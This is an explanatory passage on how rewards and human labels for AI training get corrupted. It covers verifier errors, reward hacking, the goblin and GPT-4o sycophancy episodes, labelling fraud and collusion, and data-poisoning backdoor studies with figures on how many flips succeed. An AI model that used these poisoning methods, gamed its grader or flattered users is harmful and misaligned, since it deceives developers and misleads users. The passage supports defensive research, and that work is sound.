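C_s turns any true reward into an observed reward of 1 when the robot is in the shower, and leaves the true reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. An agent is judged by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for its world would have collected.

Their no-free-lunch theorem uses the mirror worlds to show that, when any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret has a lower bound. Avoiding the suspicious state doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes can't tell whether baking is the one activity whose reward really is corrupt.

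An agent that allows for corrupted rewards can do as badly as one that takes every reward at face value. Everitt and colleagues showed this for an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible worlds and maximises its expected true reward. The task was easy because the agent could reach any state and stay there, many states had high true rewards, and only a few were corrupt. They still constructed cases with just two corrupt states in which the agent's long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it loses 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent explores, settles on the state that looks best and never gets the evidence that would show its mistake.

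In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every observation of the shower's reward comes from a corrupted sensor. Everitt and colleagues' solution, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful.

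An agent can provably learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a source known to be safe or from more than 2q sources, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right value. If at most one source is corrupt, three sources are always enough. Two are enough if they agree, because they could share an error only if both were corrupt.

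A developer could use a check on its own machines as the safe place and take the majority vote from several graders. Three reward models trained on the same poisoned dataset would not count as three sources, because they could all be wrong in the same way. The proof also assumes that an uncorrupted source always gives the exact true reward, and researchers who agree with each other 77% of the time fall well short of that.

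Everitt and colleagues also studied an agent that limits the damage without identifying the corrupt states. It chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its regret per step is at most about 0.06. They describe a version for more realistic tasks but consider it unsuitable for practical use, because it would have to estimate the value of every possible policy.

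### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply similar reasoning to language models trained with automatic checks. They divide responses into three groups: correct responses, which always pass the check; rejected responses, which are wrong and fail it; and accepted errors, which are wrong but pass. The verifier (the program that does the checking) stays fixed throughout training.

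They then give the developer a log that records every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients at each step, but has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. They prove three limits on what anyone can do with this log.

By Proposition 4.1, an alarm computed from the training log has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. Suppose two training runs have the same verifier, starting policy and random choices. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Both runs draw the same first prompt and produce the same response, so the verifier gives the same verdict and the policy gets the same update. Every later step matches for the same reason. The two logs are therefore identical, and the alarm goes off in both runs or in neither.

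Proposition 4.2 considers a developer who knows that the verifier accepts some errors and wants to find them. For any method that uses only the log, and for any accepted response, the log is consistent with a possible truth under which the method mislabels that response at least half the time.

In Proposition 4.3, Moya and colleagues consider whether a developer can make errors rarer without identifying each one. They prove that no adjustment based only on the log can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses. The log is equally consistent with any division of the accepted responses into right and wrong and with the reverse division, so an adjustment that helps under one does harm under the other. This applies to the KL penalty too, because the penalty depends only on the policy.

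These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible truth, but they do not imply that every monitor fails on every task. The log contains the full text of the responses, and a programmer who reads one may see at once that the code merely prints memorised outputs, because the programmer has knowledge of the task that the verifier lacks. The propositions follow almost directly from the assumption that nothing in the log depends on correctness, but they show that more data from the same verifier can never replace that knowledge.

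Errors that a verifier accepts can also become more common during training, even though they receive no more reward than correct answers. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, a prompt has one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response. Whichever of the two accepted responses is more common at the start increases its lead over the other. In simulations with a broader range of responses, correctness fell throughout when errors made up half of the accepted responses at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising. The harm from the same flawed verifier can therefore range from slight to severe, depending on the starting policy.

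### An experiment with audits

Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using a task in which the model replaces a string of digits according to given rules. A response is correct only if every digit is right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt includes a hint with the last two digits right and mistakes in the others, so copying the hint passes the check without solving the task. Before the main training, they trained the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that pass the check and 40% wrong responses that fail it.

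After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, and 2.2% were correct.

The researchers then repeated the training with audits, each of which reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. A simple use of this information would be to push down the probability of every error found. But the same weights produce right and wrong answers, and in one of the simulations this simple correction at first reduced both. Their method, projected audit correction, therefore removes part of the push:

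weight change = A − λ × (E − the part of E that points along A)

Here A is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, E is the direction that raises the probability of audited errors fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The remaining push does not immediately change the overall acceptance rate. Since accepted responses are either correct or errors, any probability the push takes from errors must go to correct responses.

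The model answered 97.2% of test questions correctly when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. Partial audits can work because the developer can weight each error found more heavily to make up for those that went unaudited. If the chance of an audit is one in four, each error found counts four times. This gives the right correction on average, but the estimate becomes noisy when audits are rare.

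The improvement is large, but the task was designed to make cheating easy and the audits were always right. Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate audits can weaken the correction. Many audits would be inaccurate on work as hard to judge as research proposals. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses is also a lot of work. If the verifier accepted half of the 80,000 responses in the earlier example, it would mean checking 10,000. A better way of choosing which responses to audit might reduce that number.

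The experiment also shows that validation reward can fail to reveal a bad grader. During reinforcement fine-tuning, Microsoft's service reports the average score on the training prompts and on a separate validation set. Its guide says that both should generally rise, and that a large divergence between them suggests reward hacking. Comparing the averages can reveal a fault that affects the two sets differently, for example when someone alters only the training scores. But the same grader normally scores both sets, so both averages can rise while the answers get worse. The 99.4% acceptance rate was on test prompts, so a developer relying on the verifier's score would have thought the model was nearly perfect.

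### From a flawed grader to a corrupted one

The verifier in this experiment does what its designers told it to do, so the flaw is one of validity. The three propositions also apply to a corrupted grader if the delivered score follows a fixed rule that depends only on the prompt and the response, and if the developer has no other way to get the agreed score. A downloaded reward model with a hidden bias meets both conditions if the developer has no clean copy. The log is then the same as it would be if the scores were faithful and the responses the model favours really were better.

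A developer who can rerun the agreed grader can expose the tampering by rescoring the answers. Careless tampering may also show up in the log. If a router swaps scores at random, the same answer might get a 1 one day and a 0 the next, which would never happen with a fixed pass–fail test. An attacker who starts halfway through the run may cause a visible jump in the scores.

A corrupted grader can also reject correct responses, as it does in the score swap. This breaks one of Moya and colleagues' assumptions. The limits on detection, identification and control still hold, because allowing wrongful rejections only adds to the possible truths the developer has to consider. The guarantee for the audit method does not hold without further conditions, because the method audits only accepted responses and would miss a right answer that wrongly received a 0.

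### The goblins

A skewed reward can survive several model releases even when its effects are visible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

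The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" option accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs then became example answers for further training.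 Many examples in GPT-5.5's training data contained goblins or gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although that model never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of these and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

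The reward favoured something its designers had not intended, but nobody had tampered with it, so this was a failure of validity. OpenAI's account of how the habit spread is an inference from its data. The episode is still relevant to deliberate corruption, because a reward biased on purpose could persist in the same way. OpenAI notes that the problem did not show up as a falling test result or a jump in a training metric. People noticed it because goblins are strange, and the word was easy to count once someone had suggested it. A reward that slightly favoured one company's products would leave no similarly obvious word to search for.

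## How outsiders can reach the human labels

Someone who has never worked for the developer, such as a vendor's labeller, could also introduce a bias as persistent as the goblins. Scale AI runs one of the largest labelling platforms, Outlier, where freelancers write prompts and rank answers. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by the European privacy group noyb, and its customers include Meta, OpenAI and Google. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Surge AI works with Anthropic, according to AFP (2025).

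Vendors may themselves subcontract the labelling. Germany's international development agency, GIZ (2026), describes opaque supply chains across South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where many workers have very short contracts and no written terms. The developer may therefore have no contract with the worker who chooses between two responses. That worker may not know whose model the choice will train. Outlier, for example, does not reveal its clients.

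Vendors check identity and work at several points:

| Stage | Typical check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Phone number, address, tax details, identity document, selfie | Who will do the work |
| Joining a project | Skills test, sometimes proof of location | Who took the test |
| Labelling | Repeat identity checks, fraud detection, screen captures on some projects | Whose judgement the label reflects |
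| Review | A more experienced worker rereads some of the labels | Whether the reviewer is careful and honest |
| Delivery | The developer inspects a sample | Everything outside the sample |

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* says the company verifies workers' identities and skills when they sign up and at regular intervals afterwards, using services such as Persona, an identity-checking company. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* allows it to ask for proof of identity and location, either for the whole platform or for certain projects. These checks make it harder to register a fictitious worker, but they are less useful against a real account holder who lets someone else do the labelling between checks.

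Outsiders have already exploited weaknesses in this system. There is public evidence of account fraud and careless work, and thieves took data from Mercor in a breach involving LiteLLM, software for reaching many AI models. Experiments have shown that false labels can change a model, but there appears to be no public case of labellers secretly agreeing to slant a production model.

### Accounts for sale

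Outlier pays people according to the country they live in, so an American or European account can be worth much more than a Kenyan or Indian one. Reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers investigated the resulting market for accounts in AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Some people sell accounts outright. Others hire a "tasker" in a poorer country to do the work under their account, and the two split the wage.

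The reporters first posed as a resident of Spain. A contact with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in that resident's name, and said this method produced ten working accounts a day. The contact connected through a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in another country. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed the identity check.

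The reporters then tried to buy an account. A seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. They paid the first $100 and received nothing, so at least some sellers in this market defraud their buyers.

The reporters' last experiment produced better evidence that the method works. Posing as a Romanian account holder, they offered taskers 40% of an account's earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One had worked on a Canadian account the week before for half the pay, and showed the reporters that account. Another sent images of work on an Italian account, with dates and project names.

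Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, about 40 of which were later removed for policy violations. Internal records also showed that Scale AI had fought such fraud and restricted users from some countries. The number of groups gives only a rough idea of the market's size, because an offer doesn't always lead to a working account, as the failed purchase shows.

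A saboteur could use the same market and would be paid for the labelling, but could not choose the client or subject. The Canadian account had no tasks that week, and the Italian account's project had ended. Someone trying to slant a particular company's model might have to wait a long time for the right project, or buy many accounts.

The people AlgorithmWatch met wanted money, which gave them a reason to label well. The tasker with the Canadian account said accounts get suspended when people submit poor work. Their labelling is still a breach of integrity if the developer specified who should do it, for example native speakers of Italian or chemists with a degree, but the labels may be good.

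Outlier would not tell the reporters whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. A spokesperson said every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company uses behavioural signals to detect fraud. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany had noticed it was banning many more people.

### Groups acting together

One person the reporters spoke to claimed to manage a team of taskers in Kenya and complained that Outlier had blocked all 40 of the team's accounts. The blocking shows that the platform's defences can work, but if the claim is true, one person had been running 40 accounts that appeared to belong to separate workers.

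This matters because developers often ask several labellers to judge the same comparison and keep the majority's choice. That removes most honest mistakes, since two people rarely misread the same response in the same way. It is a weaker defence against people who have agreed on their answers. Suppose three labellers judge each comparison, the vendor assigns them at random, and a group controls a fraction p of a large project's accounts. The group then has a majority on this fraction of comparisons:

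3p² − 2p³

A group with 5% of the accounts controls 0.7% of the results, and one with 20% controls 10.4%. These figures are slightly too low, because an honest labeller will sometimes side with the group by mistake. Forty accounts spread evenly across Outlier's 900,000 workers would achieve almost nothing, but on a specialist project with 200 labellers they would make up 20% of the accounts. Projects that need rare expertise are therefore more exposed, although their vendors may know the workers better.

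A group could label honestly on most subjects and coordinate its labels on only one. Its members would then have good records, and when two of them judged the same comparison, their agreement would make both look reliable. The vendor might be more likely to find the group through shared devices, payment details or working hours than through the labels. AlgorithmWatch did not report that the Kenyan team had slanted any labels, and the team's manager was looking for paid work.

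### Bribed and aggrieved reviewers

A bribed reviewer can do more damage than a bribed labeller. If one reviewer checks the work of 20 people and can overturn their choices, someone who bribes that reviewer can change labels from all 20. Taking a majority vote among the labellers doesn't prevent this if the review comes after the vote. The reviewer is also the person who would normally notice a problem. But a vendor that keeps the original labels can see how often each reviewer overturns them and on which subjects.

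There appears to be no public case of someone bribing a label reviewer, but workers have plenty of grievances that might motivate them to take a bribe. The companies that manage this work face accusations of underpayment and wage theft, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Labellers in Kenya told AFP that Remotasks, a sister platform of Outlier, suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 without paying wages it owed. The country's data labellers' association was considering legal action. Remotasks's parent company said it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for every completed task.

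A grievance is poor evidence of sabotage, because most workers with a complaint about pay don't deliberately corrupt the data. The only direct account of sabotage still comes from an anonymous contractor who admitted choosing the worst outputs. But a worker who has lost several weeks' pay may be easier to bribe, so a developer that wants workers to label honestly has a practical reason to ask how its vendors treat them.

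### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Careless work is much easier to document than sabotage. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several, then discarded the answers of 23 for inattention and poor quality. This raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Labellers who want to finish quickly can now also get their answers from a chatbot.

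It is unclear how many crowdworkers do this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text. It also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, admitted using them for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers had noticed chatbot use. The other 56 may have missed it, or their workers may not have used chatbots. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

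The researchers who noticed chatbot use relied mainly on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers. Writing style can't reveal chatbot use when labellers only click on the response they prefer. Attempts to copy or paste are another signal. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. That suggests widespread chatbot use, but people also copy text for innocent reasons.

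An AI agent can also do the whole task without a person. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answered surveys while posing as a human. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood did not measure how many such agents were taking surveys.

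Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure it. They designed 12 tests and gave them to AI agents and to 211 people whom they watched in person. They kept the five tests that most people passed and many agents failed. One of these measured typing patterns, and others contained instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted anyone who failed at least one of the five tests:

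| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% |

MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Some of the people who failed the tests may have pasted in text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss people who ask a chatbot for help but type the answers themselves.

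A study by the company Prolific and academic collaborators found far fewer automated responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Most of the flagged responses were so poor that lead author Andrew Gordon suspected old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detection tool. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, which may partly explain the low numbers. Both studies found that MTurk was by far the worst source, so the choice of platform matters.

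None of these figures measures how often paid labellers use chatbots to choose between responses, and the incentives for labelling may differ from those for surveys. In a worst-case trial by Zhang and colleagues, an expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the tests never detected, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. One seller told AlgorithmWatch of an Outlier account that paid $35 an hour. At that rate, 22.5 minutes would earn about $13, so the same agent would make a profit, though a saboteur might be willing to run it at a loss.

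Developers may treat labels as independent when the labellers all asked the same chatbot. Three matching labels would then amount to one opinion, and a majority vote would preserve the chatbot's biases. The experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* showed the same problem, to a lesser degree, among people who only looked at a chatbot's suggestion before deciding. A response that an outsider wrote to manipulate a judge model might also influence a labeller who pastes it into a chatbot, since the agents that failed the transparent-text tests followed instructions in the material they were reading.

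### The cost of watching workers

Vendors can discourage account sharing and chatbot use by monitoring workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on monitored projects, Outlier's software captures the worker's screen about once a minute. The images may include private messages or other browser tabs. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. Automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on those projects.

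On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb alleges that Scale AI's Outlier platform tracks workers invasively and forces them to undergo biometric checks to earn money. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), noyb also alleges that some workers received no answer when they asked for their personal data and, in the French complaint, that one tracker logged cursor movements and keyboard input. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when EconoTimes reported them.

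Scale told Reuters that the claims were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, obtains workers' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said that workers activate the screen-recording tool themselves. Popular AI found, however, that Scale's own notice gives the company's "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as the legal basis for screen monitoring.

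Monitoring burdens honest workers as well as fraudulent ones, and it may also harm the developer. Screenshots of labelling work can contain unreleased model outputs, so storing them creates another opportunity for theft. A false accusation of fraud can also leave a reliable labeller with a grievance. Monitoring would still miss a worker who follows every rule about devices and identity but deliberately chooses the worse response.

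### Users as labellers

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response, the developer gets a rating of that one response instead of a comparison. The developer can train a reward model to predict how likely a response is to get a thumbs-up, then combine that prediction with its other scores.

The weight given to each score can change which reply is rewarded more. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a bad business plan. The developer's main reward model gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the model trained on user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54, but if they make up half, the flattering reply does, 0.70 to 0.60. The order changes when the weight on user ratings passes 37.5%, even though neither reward model has changed.

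Something similar may have happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

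OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. This test was not fully independent of the training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn users' approval was likely to do well on those. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

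The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. It promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to what testers notice in conversation. These changes improve the chance of catching a bad model before release, but they would do less to identify false ratings in the training data.

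The users in this episode were honest, and the fault was in how OpenAI used their ratings. But their feedback probably helped to change a model that hundreds of millions of people used, and anyone with an account can give feedback. Unlike a paid labeller, an attacker using the product could choose the prompts, and therefore the subject. A few thousand false ratings would be a tiny share of millions of honest ones about cooking or homework, but they might be the majority on a small company's product. Their effect would depend on how the developer filters and weights ratings, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives no figures for either.

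## What corrupted labels do to a model

Flipping 10% of the labels at random weakens a reward model's preferences, but concentrating those flips on one topic reverses its preferences on that topic. The table extends that earlier example to the policy. It assumes 30,000 comparisons, and in each one the better response should score 2 points higher than the other. In the last two rows, all the flips fall on a topic that makes up 10% of the data.

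| Labels | Better response wins | Gap learned | Odds that the policy writes the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 88% | +2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 10% flipped at random | 80% | +1.4 | 4.1 to 1 |
| One topic flipped: that topic | 12% | −2 | 1 to 7.4 |
| One topic flipped: all other topics | 88% | +2 | 7.4 to 1 |

The last column assumes that the policy was equally likely to write either response before training and that β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 1. Random errors weaken a preference but can't reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels. Some training methods correct for a known rate of random errors, but correcting for a 10% rate on the flipped topic would widen the false gap from −2 to about −3.7.

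An attacker can erase the preference on a topic by flipping only some of its labels. If a topic has 300 comparisons, with 264 favouring the better response and 36 favouring the other, flipping 114 of the 264 leaves 150 on each side. Those 114 flips are 0.38% of the whole dataset. An attacker who can only add comparisons needs 228, because a flip removes a correct label as well as adding a false one.

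These calculations treat each topic as separate. A real reward model uses the same weights for every topic, so honest labels on related topics may partly repair the damage. The damage may also spread, as it did when fine-tuning on harmful pairs from one domain inverted a reward model's preferences in seven others.

### The first experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious labeller trying to plant a backdoor. They started from about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which labellers had picked the less harmful of two responses. In a small share of these comparisons, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and checked how often each scored the safe response above the harmful one.

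Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut that figure from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models now scored harmful text higher slightly more often than not. Altering 4% brought the figure down to about 30%, and altering more than 5% had little further effect. Without the trigger, the reward models were as accurate as before, even with 10% of the data altered, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

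The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained policies against the poisoned reward models and had a clean reward model judge their answers to 224 test prompts. The backdoor appeared once they altered about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. At 3%, it appeared only if they trained the policy for two passes over the data instead of one, or if they altered only comparisons with prompts about murder. The murder backdoor had only a limited effect on other harmful topics. They thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, even though their set-up had no checks for adversarial labels and reused the attacker's prompts when training the policy.

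RLHFPoison, which Wang and colleagues published the same year, works without a trigger. It flips selected labels so that the reward model favours longer responses. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) ran it on three models and two large public datasets, flipping 5% of the labels and training with DPO. Responses became 25–44% longer with one dataset and 55–163% longer with the other. Longer answers are fairly harmless, but they are easy to measure and show that flipped labels can change a policy's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

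An attacker might prefer to plant opinions. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They left the existing labels unchanged and added 3,500 new pairs to a dataset of 349,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000. Before the attack, the reward models scored the planted text above the reply people preferred in 14–67% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the text was positive or negative. Afterwards, they did so in 80–95% of cases. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%.

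The policies changed too. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained them with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy wrote 32 replies to each prompt and the highest-scoring one became an example for the next round. In most of their experiments, a single round doubled the frequency of the planted text. However, the policy had also learned from some of the planted replies before any scoring began, so the reward model did not cause the whole effect. The attack was weaker when they trained the reward model and the policy on separate data.

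Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built *PoisonBench* to compare many models under the same kinds of attack. Some of its attacks insert chosen content into responses, and others weaken a trait such as helpfulness when a trigger is present. *BadReward* (2025) extended such attacks to image generators. Its attacker supplies subtly altered images for other people to label. These images distort the reward model and push the generator towards biased or violent pictures of particular subjects. Checking the labellers would not expose the attack, because they label the images honestly.

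### Why the policy is harder to corrupt

A reward model only has to rank the responses it receives, whereas a policy has to write the unwanted response. Suppose a policy starts out giving a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000, and a poisoned reward model scores that answer 2 points above every alternative. The reward model ranks the harmful answer first in every comparison, but the best policy under the usual objective gives it only about 0.7% of the time if β is 1, or about 5% if β is 0.5. With β at 1, the score gap has to reach about 7 points before the harmful answer is as likely as all the others combined.

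Training may not get even that far, because it reinforces only what the policy writes. With eight responses to each prompt, this policy would write a harmful answer for fewer than 1% of prompts. A labeller can't make up for this by marking more of the policy's answers as good, since the reward model now does the scoring. According to Rando and Tramèr, poisoning more of the data helps the attacker because it strengthens the reward model's false preference and puts the trigger in more of the policy's training prompts. They also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to cope with labellers who often disagree.

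*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a similar gap can appear with DPO, which has no separate reward model. The paper mainly studies poisoned datasets that also raise a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use them. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, the attack succeeded on 82–100% of test inputs across 30 combinations of task, model and attack route, with 2–10% of the examples poisoned.

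They then tried DPO, with poison in 10% of the preference pairs. This time they aimed to make the model produce unprompted negative views of AI whenever the subject came up. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia did so on 30% of new prompts about AI, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 7%, up from 1% for both before the attack.

The models had nevertheless learned to prefer the poisoned responses. Before training, Pythia gave the poisoned response a higher probability than the other response in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and afterwards in 98.7%. For Qwen2.5 the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that the reason may be DPO's objective, which rewards a model for preferring one response to another, not for writing it. Suppose training raises the probability of a poisoned response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and lowers that of the other response from 1 in 100 to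 1 in 2,000. The model would then prefer the poisoned response by two to one, but would still write something else more than 99% of the time.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a few bad labels can easily control a model's behaviour, although it rests on one run per model and one kind of behaviour. The lower figure could still matter commercially, because many customers would see the criticism if an assistant criticised a company in 7% of its answers about that company.

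A small share of false labels can be enough to promote one chosen response. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked a public dataset of 30,000 comparisons about safety. They picked the response that a clean reward model scored lowest, and flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, made a reward model with 7 billion parameters rank it above practically all others. In a second test, they picked a response at random and also trained a policy. The policy gave that response less than 1% of the time without the attack, 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were false, and 99% of the time when 5% were.

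| Study | Share poisoned | Learned preference | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the policy | Safe response scored higher in 44% of pairs, down from 75% | Backdoor works |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1–5% | Planted text favoured in 80–95% of pairs | Planted text about twice as frequent after one round |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | 0.3% for the reward model, 1% for the policy | Chosen response promoted in nearly 100% of comparisons | Chosen response given 93% of the time |
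| Wu, Hong and colleagues | 10% | Poisoned response favoured in about 99% of training pairs | Unwanted behaviour on 7–30% of new prompts |

The attackers' aims probably explain much of the difference. Promoting a single response is a narrow goal, and the safety dataset made it easier because it contains many identical responses to a limited set of prompts. A few flips could cover most of the comparisons that involved the chosen response or a similar one. Rando and Tramèr wanted a trigger that would unlock harmful answers to any prompt, including prompts on subjects the attacker had not tampered with. Wu, Wang and colleagues also tested their attack on simulated robots, but it was far less reliable there, succeeding only slightly more than half the time on two of the three tasks with 10% of the labels flipped. They ran the language-model experiment only once.

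### Choosing which labels to flip

Rando and Tramèr poisoned a random sample of comparisons in most of their experiments, and found that picking the most harmful ones made little difference. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that selection mattered much more under DPO. Using the same Anthropic data, they trained a model on clean labels, then identified the pairs with the most influence on training and poisoned only those. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs this way produced about as harmful a model as poisoning 4–5% at random.

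A real labeller would struggle to do the same. The influential pairs differed between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with the other two models', while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top pairs. The attacker therefore needs the full dataset and either the target model or something very close to it. A dataset host or a malicious training platform might have both, but a contractor who sees a few hundred comparisons does not.

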